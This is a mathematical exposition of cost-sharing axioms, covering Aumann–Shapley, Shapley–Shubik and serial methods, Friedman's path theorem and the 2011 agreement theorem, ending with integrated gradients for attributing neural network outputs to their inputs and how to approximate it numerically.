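The cost function has a kink at the halfway point, but the diagonal only crosses it, so the integral is well defined.

### The axioms of 1982

In 1982 two papers justified these prices by axioms on cost functions and quantities. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. Independently, Mirman and Tauman reached the same prices in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* and stressed that their axioms use no notion from game theory. Their list has five axioms:

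- Completeness, which they call cost sharing: revenue equals cost.
- Additivity, now applied to prices.
- Positivity: if the cost never falls as outputs rise towards $q$, no price is negative.
- Consistency: if the cost depends only on the total quantity, every good has the price that a single good would have in that total quantity.
- Rescaling: a change of unit changes the price to match, so a price per ton is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.

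Samet and Tauman illustrate consistency with a factory that makes red and blue cars. If color does not affect the cost, a red car and a blue car must have the same price. Consistency and completeness together give proportionality, which means that agents pay in proportion to their demands when the cost depends only on the total demand.

The derivation of the diagonal from the axioms uses the same powers of sums as the argument for non-atomic games. In the earlier example, the cost is $(2x_1+x_2)^3$ and the demand is one unit of each good. If the firm measures good 1 in half units, the demand for it becomes 2 and the cost becomes the cube of the total quantity. All three units then have the same price by consistency, and that price is $27/3 = 9$ by completeness. A full unit of good 1 is two half units, so it costs 18 by rescaling. The Shapley–Shubik method can divide this cost differently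 because it satisfies rescaling but not consistency.

In general, let the cost be $(c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n)^k$ with positive coefficients, and let $s = c_1q_1+\dots+c_nq_n$. The same reasoning gives

$$p_i = c_i\,s^{k-1} = \int_0^1 k\,c_i\,(ts)^{k-1}\,dt ,$$

and the integrand is the partial derivative of the cost at $tq$. Combinations of such powers yield every polynomial that is zero at the origin, and additivity extends the formula to them.

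The last step covers continuously differentiable costs. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a polynomial whose partial derivatives differ from those of $F$ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere up to $q$. Let $D$ be the difference between $F$ and the polynomial. Then $\varepsilon(x_1+\dots+x_n) + D$ and $\varepsilon(x_1+\dots+x_n) - D$ never decrease, so by positivity the prices for $D$ lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that the prices for $F$ equal the diagonal integral.

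Samet and Tauman also found out what completeness contributes. Without it, the other four axioms allow exactly the prices

$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(tq)\,d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ is any non-negative measure on the interval from 0 to 1. The prices still depend only on marginal costs along the diagonal, but the weighting is free. Putting all the weight on $t = 1$ gives marginal cost pricing. Completeness forces the even weighting, because for a single good the weighted integral of $F'$ must equal $F(q)/q$ whatever $F$ is. A firm that does not need to break even could thus accept every other axiom and still charge marginal costs. For an attribution that has to account for a whole change, this freedom disappears.

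### Young's alternative to additivity

Additivity makes calculation easier but is less directly connected with fairness. Samet and Tauman show that two other axioms can replace it. One requires a bundle of goods to cost as much as its parts combined, and the other concerns groups of goods that the firm produces independently.

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, departed further from earlier work by starting from the managers inside a firm. A cost-sharing rule gives each product manager a reason to change the production process to his own advantage. Young therefore required monotonicity, meaning that a product's unit price must not rise if its marginal cost falls at all levels of output. He proved that the Aumann–Shapley method is the only symmetric method that satisfies this condition.

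Marginal cost prices scaled to cover the total cost violate Young's condition. Suppose a firm makes one unit each of two products at a cost of $10x_1 + 10x_2$, so each has a price of 10. The manager of product 1 then introduces a process that reduces its cost to $10x_1 - 5x_1^2$. The total cost falls to 15, but the marginal cost of product 1 at one unit is now zero. Scaled marginal cost pricing therefore assigns the whole 15 to product 2, even though its costs have not changed. Aumann–Shapley prices are 5 and 10, so the saving goes to product 1.

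Monotonicity alone does not single out the diagonal path. Under the Shapley–Shubik method, too, a product's share falls when its marginal cost falls everywhere, and interchangeable products pay the same. Symmetry in Young's theorem must therefore mean more than equal treatment of interchangeable products. It must also rule out methods such as Shapley–Shubik, as consistency and rescaling do in the theorems of 1982. The Shapley value for finite games has a similar characterization, with a player's contributions to coalitions in place of marginal costs.

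### Three methods and the axioms that separate them

Friedman and Moulin's comparison, a 1995 working paper published in a journal in 1999, adds a third method. Moulin and Shenker had proposed this method in *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992) for agents who share a technology with one output. With $n$ agents, the agent with the lowest demand, $q_1$, pays $1/n$ of the cost of producing $nq_1$. The agent with the next lowest demand, $q_2$, pays the same amount plus $1/(n-1)$ of the cost of raising output from $nq_1$ to $q_1 + (n-1)q_2$, and so on up to the largest demand. An agent's bill therefore does not depend on how far larger demands exceed his own.

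The extension to different goods is a path method. All demands grow at the same speed from zero, and each one stops when it reaches its final quantity. For the cost $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at demands of 2 and 1, both demands first grow to 1, where the cost is 8 and each agent owes 4. Agent 1's demand then grows alone to 2, which raises the cost to 27, and agent 1 pays the additional 19.

Friedman and Moulin consider four axioms beyond additivity and dummy. Scale invariance requires that shares do not depend on units. The second axiom is proportionality, which they call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods. Demand monotonicity requires that an agent who demands more never pays less. The fourth axiom limits what an agent pays when the cost depends only on the total quantity. A natural cap is the total cost if every agent demanded as much as this one. In the example, agent 2 should then pay at most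 8, the cost of two units.

| Method | How demands grow from zero | Shares of $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$ | Axioms that characterize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | In proportion to their final quantities | 18 and 9 | Scale invariance, proportionality |
| Shapley–Shubik | One at a time, averaged over all orders | 17 and 10 | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity, equal treatment |
| Serial | At equal speed until each is complete | 23 and 4 | Demand monotonicity, upper bound |

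Scale invariance and demand monotonicity alone characterize the random order methods, a larger family that may weight some orders more than others. Adding equal treatment of the agents leaves only the Shapley–Shubik method.

Friedman and Moulin also show that no other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy, so each method violates the two axioms that its row does not list. Serial cost sharing fails scale invariance because "equal speed" has no meaning without a common unit. If the firm doubles the unit for good 1, both demands equal 1 and grow along the diagonal, and the shares change from 23 and 4 to 18 and 9. This matters little when everyone orders the same product, but is a serious defect when one good is measured in liters and another in hours.

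### When a larger demand lowers the bill

The Aumann–Shapley method fails demand monotonicity. Take the cost

$$F(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2},$$

with $F(0,0) = 0$, and let agent 2 demand one unit. The function has constant returns to scale, so the price of good 1 equals its marginal cost at the final demands, $x_2^2/(x_1+x_2)^2$. If agent 1 also demands one unit, the price is $1/4$ and he pays 0.25. If he demands three units, the price falls to $1/16$ and he pays only 0.1875. The total cost has meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and agent 2's bill has gone from 0.25 to 0.5625 for the same single unit.

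Either good alone costs nothing, so the Shapley–Shubik method splits the total cost equally. Agent 1's share rises from 0.25 to 0.375 under this method and from 0.25 to 0.5 under serial cost sharing.

Under the Aumann–Shapley method, a larger order for good 1 tilts the whole diagonal, so the method reprices every unit of good 1, not just the added ones, at points where that good is more plentiful relative to good 2. In this example, the marginal cost of good 1 is enough lower at those points that the total charge for good 1 falls. An agent who needs one unit could order three, discard two and save money at his neighbor's expense.

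This cost function is not differentiable at the origin. Its partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1/4$ along the ray through $(1,1)$ and $1/16$ along the ray through $(3,1)$, so it has no limit there. The example is therefore outside the class of smooth costs in the 1982 theorems. The same failure occurs with $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2+0.1)$, which is smooth and non-decreasing for all non-negative demands. Agent 1 pays about 0.238 for one unit and about 0.209 for three.

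Defenders of the method can reply that the objection assumes one agent who controls the whole demand for a good. The telephone rates were meant for many small users. Each pays the price times his own use, and his own calls hardly affect the price, so using more costs him more. Mirman and Tauman proved that, for a general class of cost functions, an equilibrium exists in which consumers facing these prices choose exactly the quantities used to compute them. In *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, Mirman, Samet and Tauman add that a regulator can compute the prices from the cost function and the quantities alone, without knowing the consumers' demand functions.

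The alternatives also have incentive problems. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, a paper on goods that come in indivisible units, treats each unit as a player and charges each agent the sum of his units' Shapley values. This is the only method that satisfies additivity, dummy, and the property that agents never gain by splitting or merging their demands. The Shapley–Shubik method lacks this last property. In the example, an agent who orders three units under one name pays 0.375, but he pays only about 0.271 in total if he orders one unit from each of three accounts. Charging by the unit prevents this but does not restore demand monotonicity, since an agent's bill still falls from about 0.278 for two units to about 0.271 for three.

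Friedman and Moulin showed that a method satisfying additivity, dummy and proportionality cannot also satisfy demand monotonicity. Whether this is acceptable depends on who controls the demands. The lack of demand monotonicity is a serious problem when two divisions of a firm can inflate their orders, but it matters little with thousands of telephone users. In a pure attribution problem, the variables are not agents who choose their values, so the argument about incentives does not apply. It is still odd that a larger increase in a variable can give it a smaller share of a larger total, even when the function never falls as that variable rises.

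### Friedman's theorem

All three methods are path methods or averages of them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gives a direct proof that additive methods have to take this form. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, restate the theorem with its assumptions:

- The baseline is zero demand, and $F(0) = 0$.
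- The cost function is continuously differentiable.
- The cost function is non-decreasing in every demand.
- No agent's share is ever negative.

Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. For each demand vector $q$ there is then a probability distribution $\mu_q$ over the monotone paths from 0 to $q$ such that, for every cost function $F$,

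$$A_i(q,F) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(F)\,d\mu_q(\gamma),$$

where $A_i^{\gamma}(F)$ is agent $i$'s share under the path method for $\gamma$. The distribution may change with $q$ but not with $F$. It may also spread over infinitely many paths.

One direction is easy to prove, because every path method has the three properties, averaging preserves them, and a non-decreasing cost can't produce a negative share on a monotone path. A version with whole-number demands shows why the converse holds. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) represents methods for such demands as flows through a network. The nodes are the grid points between 0 and $q$, and each step adds one unit of one good.

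Agent $i$'s share can depend only on the increases in cost along steps that add good $i$. Suppose $F$ and $G$ have the same increases along these steps. Let $F^0$ and $G^0$ be $F$ and $G$ with the quantity of good $i$ set to zero. Then $F + G^0 = G + F^0$. Agent $i$ pays nothing under $F^0$ or $G^0$ by the dummy axiom, so by additivity agent $i$ pays the same under $F$ and $G$.

Additivity and non-negative shares also make agent $i$'s share a weighted sum of these increases. No weight can be negative, because a cost function that rises with good $i$ only along the corresponding step would then give agent $i$ a negative share. Adding a cost that depends only on the other goods can always make such a function non-decreasing, and by the dummy axiom this does not change his share.

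Completeness requires the weighted increases, summed over all agents, to equal $F(q) - F(0)$ for every $F$, so the cost at each intermediate grid point must cancel. That cost has a plus sign for steps that arrive at the point and a minus sign for steps that leave it, so the arriving and departing weights must have the same sum. The weights therefore form a flow of one unit from 0 to $q$. Every step raises one agent's demand by a unit, so the flow can't circulate, and it splits into streams that each follow a single staircase from 0 to $q$. The size of each stream is the weight of the corresponding path method. With continuous demands, integrals replace the sums and curves replace the staircases.

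Demands of 2 and 1 allow only three staircases, because the single unit of good 2 can come first, second or third. If the cost is the cube of the total quantity, successive units add 1, 7 and 19. Agent 2 pays the amount its unit adds on each staircase, and the three methods differ only in the weights they give the staircases.

| Method | Good 2 first (pays 1) | Good 2 second (pays 7) | Good 2 third (pays 19) | Agent 2's share |
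|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 9 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Serial | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 |

For this cost function, the weights give exactly the same shares as the continuous methods. By the theorem, any other method with the three properties and non-negative shares also gives agent 2 a share between 1 and 19.

The assumptions on signs exclude paths along which an agent's demand decreases. A method based on such a path still satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy, but it can charge an agent a negative amount if his marginal cost is high where his demand decreases. The assumptions are natural in cost sharing, since serving more demand does not cost less and agents don't expect to be paid for their demand. A network's output, however, can fall as its inputs increase, which is one reason a 2017 attempt to extend the theorem to networks failed.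 Smoothness ensures that the integral exists on every path.

Friedman's theorem leaves the choice of paths open, and the other axioms narrow it. In an earlier working paper, Friedman showed that scale-invariant paths generate the scale-invariant methods and demand-monotonic paths generate the demand-monotonic ones. Adding proportionality to scale invariance leaves only the diagonal path, by the argument with powers of sums.

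The diagonal has its own drawback, because the Aumann–Shapley price does not respond to changes in marginal cost away from it. The same working paper examines a strict version of the principle that shares should follow marginal costs and finds that none of the standard methods satisfies it. In response, Friedman constructed two new methods, each averaging over infinitely many paths.

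## The 2011 theorem on when the two methods agree

The cost-sharing theorems distinguish the Aumann–Shapley method from the Shapley–Shubik method by axioms that must hold for every cost function, but the two methods can still give the same answer for a particular function. Sun and Sundararajan showed in 2011 that the methods agree for every pair of endpoints if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable function. A multilinear function is a polynomial in which every variable has degree at most one in each term, such as $3x_1x_2 - x_1x_2x_3$. An additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each, such as $x_1^5 + \sin x_2$.

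### From sharing a cost to explaining a change

Cost sharing starts from zero demand and assumes that costs never fall as demand grows. An analyst who wants to know why spending changed between two quarters starts from wherever the first quarter ended, and the function may fall as well as rise. Sun and Sundararajan therefore allow any two endpoints and accept negative attributions. If the price of a good halves, for example, the price should receive a negative attribution for the change in spending. They also assume that the analyst knows the function and both endpoints exactly, as the importing firm does when it multiplies amount, price and exchange rate.

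Applying cost sharing to the final and initial values separately, each starting from zero, and subtracting the shares is not a reliable way to attribute a change. From zero, both methods split a product equally among its factors, so each factor in the importing firm's rise from 4 to 90 would receive $30 - 4/3 \approx 28.67$, although the price rose twelvefold and the amount by only a quarter. Even a factor that had not changed would receive a third of the change. This happens because the subtraction follows a path from the first quarter's values down to zero and then up to the second quarter's, rather than the actual change between the quarters.

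Besides completeness and additivity, Sun and Sundararajan use four axioms:

- Local dummy: if $F$ does not depend on a feature anywhere in the box between the endpoints, that feature receives zero.
- Conditional nonnegativity: if $F$ never falls as a feature rises within the box, the feature's attribution is not negative when the feature goes up and not positive when it goes down.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged.
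- Anonymity: relabeling the features relabels their attributions in the same way.

Both methods satisfy all of these for every smooth function, so the axioms can single out one method only on a narrower class. Sun and Sundararajan argue for studying a narrow class because the analyst knows the function before choosing a method. A uniqueness theorem for all functions may depend on functions the analyst never uses. For example, demand monotonicity helps characterize the Shapley–Shubik method in Friedman and Moulin's comparison, but the Aumann–Shapley method also satisfies it when marginal costs never fall as any demand grows, as with a product of positive factors.

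### Functions without interactions

On additively separable functions there is nothing to choose. Let $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. By additivity, the attribution to feature $i$ is the sum of its attributions for $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on. By dummy, it receives zero for every $f_j$ except its own. For $f_i$ alone, all other features receive zero, so by completeness feature $i$ receives the whole change:

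$$A_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

The argument uses no path or gradient, so it applies to every method with these three properties. For $F = x_1^2 - 3\sqrt{x_2}$, going from $(1,4)$ to $(3,9)$, the attributions are 8 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that this covers linear, polynomial and other regression models without interactions, if the component functions are differentiable. Logistic regression without interaction terms is also covered if $F$ is the log-odds, which is linear in the features. If $F$ is the predicted probability, the features interact and the two methods can disagree.

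### Products and the reduction to orderings

The simplest interaction is the product $x_1x_2$. Along any monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the attribution to $x_1$ is the integral of $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$, which is the area $a$ under the path. When the features move one at a time, $x_1$ receives 0 if it moves first and 1 if it moves last. The path therefore gives the same attributions as a weighted average of the two orders, with weight $a$ on the order in which $x_1$ moves last. The area under the diagonal is one half, so both orders have equal weight and the result is the Shapley value.

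The same reduction works for every multilinear function of any number of features. Let $u_j$ be the fraction of the way that feature $j$ has moved from $x_j'$ to $x_j$. As a function of these fractions, $F$ is still multilinear, so it coincides with Owen's extension of its own corner values. Its partial derivatives inside the box are then averages of differences between corners. With $v(S)$ again denoting the value of $F$ when the features in $S$ have switched, a monotone path $u = \gamma(t)$ gives

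$$A_i^\gamma = \sum_{S\not\ni i} w_{i,S}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w_{i,S} = \int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t)\prod_{j\in S}\gamma_j(t)\prod_{j\notin S\cup\{i\}}\bigl(1-\gamma_j(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

If each feature $j$ has an independent random threshold, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and switches when $\gamma_j(t)$ reaches that threshold, then $w_{i,S}$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ switch before feature $i$. Every monotone path thus defines a random order of the features. The path integral is the average contribution of feature $i$ in that random order, so it can be written as a sum over finitely many corners. On the diagonal, the thresholds are Owen's random arrival times, so the weights are those of the Shapley value.

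Other paths give other weights, which may vary with the endpoints. Under serial cost sharing of $x_1x_2$ with demands of 1 and 1, the path is the diagonal and the two orders have equal weight. With demands of 2 and 1, agent 2 reaches its full demand when agent 1 is halfway to its own. The area under the path is then 3/4 of the rectangle, so agent 1 pays 1.5 of the total cost of 2.

Sun and Sundararajan prove more than this. On multilinear functions, any method that satisfies completeness, additivity, local dummy and conditional nonnegativity is a weighted average over orders, even if its definition mentions no path. The first part of the proof counts degrees of freedom. If $k$ features change, completeness, linearity and local dummy leave

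$$k\,2^{k-1} - 2^k + 1$$

numbers to choose. For two features there is one such number, the division of the interaction term, and for three features there are five. Weights on the orders provide exactly the same freedom, so some set of weights reproduces any given attributions, though at this stage a weight could be negative. Conditional nonnegativity excludes that. For each edge of the box, there is a multilinear function that never falls as feature $i$ rises and changes with feature $i$ along that edge only, so a negative weight there would give feature $i$ an attribution of the wrong sign.

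Affine scale invariance then requires the same weights for all endpoints, because changing units and zero points can turn any box into any other. Anonymity requires all orders to have equal weight. The result needs neither proportionality nor demand monotonicity. By additivity, it extends to sums of a multilinear and an additively separable function. Sun and Sundararajan call the common answer the Aumann–Shapley–Shubik method.

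### The importing firm

On the diagonal from $(4,1,1)$ to $(5,12,1.5)$, the firm's amount, price and exchange rate equal $4+t$, $1+11t$ and $1+t/2$, so the attributions are

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{amount}} &= \int_0^1 (1+11t)\bigl(1+\tfrac t2\bigr)\,dt = \tfrac{51.5}{6} \approx 8.58,\\
A_{\text{price}} &= 11\int_0^1 (4+t)\bigl(1+\tfrac t2\bigr)\,dt = \tfrac{374}{6} \approx 62.33,\\
A_{\text{rate}} &= \tfrac12\int_0^1 (4+t)(1+11t)\,dt = \tfrac{90.5}{6} \approx 15.08 .
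\end{aligned}$$

These are the numbers that came from averaging over the six orders. The corners of the box give them directly. For a product of three factors,

$$A_1 = (x_1-x_1')\,\frac{2x_2'x_3' + 2x_2x_3 + x_2'x_3 + x_2x_3'}{6},$$

which for the amount is $(2 + 36 + 1.5 + 12)/6$.

| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the starting point | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
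| Derivatives at the midpoint | 8.125 | 61.875 | 14.625 | 84.625 |
| Derivatives at the final point | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Aumann–Shapley and baseline Shapley (rounded) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

The shared answer is a weighted average of the other three rows, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. These are the weights used in Simpson's rule for approximating integrals, which is exact here because the integrands are quadratic.

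Sun and Sundararajan imagine that the firm uses the result to judge its departments. Manufacturing controls the amount, procurement negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. Both methods assign 62.33 to procurement and 8.58 to manufacturing, so neither department can object that the other method would have given it a better result.

With two factors, each receives its own change times the average of the other's two values. In the portfolio $r\cdot w$, this splits the interaction term $\Delta r\,\Delta w$ equally between the return and the amount invested.

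### Computing the attributions of a product

A product of $n$ factors has $2^n$ corners, so adding them up one by one soon becomes impractical. The weight of a corner depends only on how many features have switched, however, so it is enough to know the total for each number of switched features. Leave out factor $i$, number the remaining factors from 1 to $n-1$, and let $X_{k,m}$ be the sum over all ways to give $k$ of the first $m$ factors their final values and the others their initial values. The next factor is either switched or not, so

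$$X_{k,m} = x_m\,X_{k-1,m-1} + x_m'\,X_{k,m-1},$$

starting from $X_{0,0} = 1$, with terms outside the range equal to zero. The attribution is then

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}\,X_{k,n-1}.$$

For the firm's amount, the two remaining factors give $X_{0,2} = 1$, $X_{1,2} = 12 + 1.5 = 13.5$ and $X_{2,2} = 18$. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and the total is again 8.58. Computing one attribution takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ and memory proportional to $n$. With 30 factors, it takes fewer than 500 updates instead of more than 500 million corner products.

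A multilinear function with $N$ terms needs one run per term, so the time grows as $n^2N$. This is practical if the function has few terms, but $N$ can be as large as $2^n$. For a single product, the attributions can also be computed by integrating along the diagonal. The integrand is a polynomial of degree $n-1$, so Gaussian quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over chosen points, is exact with about $n/2$ points. Computing all $n$ partial derivatives of a product at one point takes about $n$ steps, so computing every attribution takes time proportional to $n^2$.

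### Why the agreement goes no further

The converse is the more surprising half of the theorem. Start with two features that both increase, and let $g = \partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ be the mixed derivative, which we take to be continuous. Draw the rectangle with $x'$ at the lower left and $x$ at the upper right. Feature 2 can climb the left edge, if it moves first, or the right edge, if it moves last, or it can rise along the diagonal. Call its attributions in these cases $L$, $R$ and $D$. At any given height, the derivative $\partial F/\partial x_2$ on the diagonal differs from its value on the left edge by the integral of $g$ over the horizontal segment between them. Adding these differences over all heights, and doing the same for the right edge, gives

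$$D - L = \iint_{\text{above}} g\,dx_1dx_2, \qquad R - D = \iint_{\text{below}} g\,dx_1dx_2,$$

where the integrals cover the triangles above and below the diagonal. This is Green's theorem applied to each triangle. The baseline Shapley method gives feature 2 the average of $L$ and $R$, which equals $D$ exactly when the two integrals are equal.

If $g$ is constant, they are equal because the triangles have the same area. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* extends this cancellation to any number of features when $F$ is an additively separable function plus products of two features. For such functions, averaging any order with its reverse gives the same result as the diagonal. With three factors, one order and its reverse are not enough. If the firm's amount moves first in one order and last in the reverse, their average is 9.5 instead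 of 8.58, and only the average over all six orders gives 8.58.

Now suppose that the methods agree for every pair of endpoints, so that the integrals of $g$ above and below the diagonal are equal in every rectangle. Dividing a rectangle into four equal quarters splits its diagonal into the diagonals of the lower-left and upper-right quarters. The integrals above and below the diagonal are therefore equal in each of these quarters. Subtracting them from the integrals for the whole rectangle leaves the upper-left quarter on one side and the lower-right quarter on the other, so $g$ has the same integral over both.

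Any small rectangle can serve as the upper-left quarter of a larger one, so the integral of $g$ over it equals the integral over a rectangle of the same dimensions one step down and to the right. Repeating the argument gives the same integral after any number of such steps. Take a point $Q$ below and to the right of a point $P$, divide the segment from $P$ to $Q$ into $m$ equal steps, and use rectangles one step wide and one step high. The average of $g$ over the rectangle at $P$ then equals its average over the rectangle at $Q$. As $m$ grows, the rectangles shrink to points, so $g(P) = g(Q)$ by continuity. Any two points have a third point below and to the right of both, so $g$ is constant. If its value is $c$, then $F - c\,x_1x_2$ has a mixed derivative of zero and is therefore additively separable.

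With more features, choose endpoints that differ in only two of them, $i$ and $j$. By the same proof, the mixed derivative for this pair cannot depend on $x_i$ or $x_j$. It may depend on other features: in the firm's case, the mixed derivative for amount and price is the exchange rate. It follows that the second derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ depends on $x_i$ alone. Subtract from $F$, for each feature, a function of that feature with the same second derivative. The remainder is linear in each feature separately, so it is multilinear. This also provides a test for membership in the class:

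$$\frac{\partial^3F}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j} = 0 \quad\text{for all } i\neq j.$$

The earlier example $x_1^2x_2$ fails the test, because the derivative is 2 with $i=1$ and $j=2$.

The proof requires the two methods to agree for all endpoints, because the quarters begin at points other than the original baseline. If the baseline is fixed, the methods can also agree on functions outside the class. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) describes a family of such cases. For example, both methods split $x_1^2x_2^2$ equally between the features from $(0,0)$ to any other point, but from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ the second feature receives 2.5 under the baseline Shapley method and about 2.83 under integrated gradients.

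### Agreement depends on the choice of variables

Changing how a variable is recorded can take a function out of the class. Suppose the firm records the logarithm $q$ of the price instead of the price. Expenditure becomes $a\,e^q c$, which is not multilinear. The Shapley value stays the same because the corners of the box have not changed. But a straight line in the new variables passes through different intermediate prices, so the Aumann–Shapley method now assigns about 5.95 to the amount, 69.67 to the price and 10.38 to the exchange rate.

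Sun and Sundararajan cite Sprumont and Wang's result that order-preserving changes of variables do not affect the Shapley–Shubik method, and remark that this carries over to the common method. As the logarithm shows, this holds on the diagonal only if the function is still in the class after the change. The theorem therefore settles the choice between the two methods once the variables are given, but choosing the variables can still require judgment.

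An advertising example in the same paper shows how much this choice can matter even when both methods agree. An advertiser pays for clicks on search engines and on other websites, which the industry calls content ads:

| | Search price per click | Search clicks | Content price per click | Content clicks | Overall price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
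| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

Spending rises from \$101 to \$400. If the analyst writes spending as total clicks times the overall price per click, both methods attribute about −\$2,397 of the change to price and about \$2,696 to clicks. If the analyst treats the two kinds of ad separately, both methods attribute \$150.50 to the two prices together and \$148.50 to clicks. The methods agree on each formula because both formulas are multilinear, but the price effect is negative in the first and positive in the second. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the separate calculation, since both prices doubled and the overall price per click fell only because cheap clicks became more common.

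### On/off features

The two methods can disagree even when every feature is either on or off, such as the presence of a word in a text. Points inside the box then have no meaning as inputs, and Owen's multilinear extension is the natural way to assign them values. But a neural network accepts any number as an input, so it already has values at those points. Integrated gradients uses the network's values, which need not match the multilinear extension. If all training inputs were zeros and ones, no training example directly fixed these values.

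A network with a single unit is enough to show the problem. Take

$$F(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

The unit $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ equals 1 if both features are on and 0 at the other three corners, like $x_1x_2$, so the baseline Shapley method gives each feature one half. Along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2 = t$, the unit is inactive until $t = 2/3$. From there to $t = 1$ its derivatives are 2 and 1, so integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Exchanging the coefficients 2 and 1 reverses these shares, even though the output stays the same for every on/off input.

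*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) compares ways to handle on/off features. One is to treat the zeros and ones as ordinary numbers and apply integrated gradients to the network itself, including at inputs between 0 and 1. Another is to replace the network with the multilinear interpolation of its outputs at the corners, where every feature is 0 or 1. The paper's preferred option is the first, which is the simplest. Integrated gradients gives the Shapley value for the interpolation, but with $m$ on/off features, building the interpolation requires the network's output at up to $2^m$ corners, and a user with those outputs could compute the Shapley value directly.

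Another option, which takes less computation, is to fill the interior with a function that is only approximately multilinear. Hama and colleagues do this for a method that explains a prediction using a table of past cases, without access to the model. At each corner, their function is the average prediction over the past cases that resemble the one being explained on a chosen set of features. Between the corners, cases that do not resemble it gradually lose weight. The function is a ratio of two multilinear functions, so the theorem does not apply exactly, but they prove that with many features the ratio is nearly multilinear over most of the box.

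This proof is weaker support than it seems, because in that part of the box the other cases have almost no weight left. The function is therefore nearly constant there, and almost all of the change to be explained happens elsewhere. Their experiment on particle-collision data with 16 features is more informative. The diagonal ordered the features by importance almost as well as the exact Shapley value did, as measured by tests that insert or delete features in that order. However, these tests check only the ranking, and two methods can rank features the same way while giving them different attributions.

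## Integrated gradients, 2017: the formula, completeness and implementation invariance

The importing firm knew its cost function as a short formula and could check every attribution by hand. A neural network is also a known function, but it may have thousands of inputs, and nobody can tell whether an attribution is right by looking at the network. Researchers had mostly tested attribution methods by experiment, for instance by altering the pixels with the largest attributions and measuring how far the score fell. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images may resemble nothing in the training data, so a drop in the score could come from the alteration, a faulty model or the attribution method. They found no experiment that could separate these causes, so they turned to axioms and arrived at the Aumann–Shapley method, which they renamed integrated gradients.

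### The formula and its computation

Networks rarely allow an exact integral along the diagonal, so in practice a sum over $m$ equally spaced points replaces it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IG}_i(x) &= (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt\\
&\approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

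One gradient call returns the partial derivatives for all features at one point, so the computation takes $m$ calls regardless of the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which is highly nonlinear.

With $m = 1$, the sum uses only the gradient at the input. In their example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from 0 to 2, that gradient is zero, although the output rises by 1. With enough steps, the sum also includes gradients at points below $x = 1$, where the derivative is 1. If the software sets the derivative at the kink to zero, the sum equals $1 - 2/m$ for every even $m$. For the importing firm, whose expenditure rose by 86, the attributions add up to $86 + 41.75/m + 2.75/m^2$.

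| Steps $m$ | Sum for $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ (true change 1) | Sum for the importing firm (true change 86) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 130.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 88.09 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 86.42 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 86.14 |

Much of this error comes from taking the gradient at the end of each step. With gradients from the middle of each step, 20 steps give the firm a total of 85.997.

Completeness provides a test of whether $m$ is large enough. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which can be computed with only two evaluations of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare this difference with the sum of the approximate attributions and to increase $m$ if the two are not close. In the ReLU example, 20 steps would fail the test at a tolerance of 5% and 40 would pass.

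The test can miss errors that cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but a single step gives 2 and −2, and both pairs sum to zero. Doubling $m$ and checking whether the individual attributions change is a stronger test, but it requires more gradient calls.

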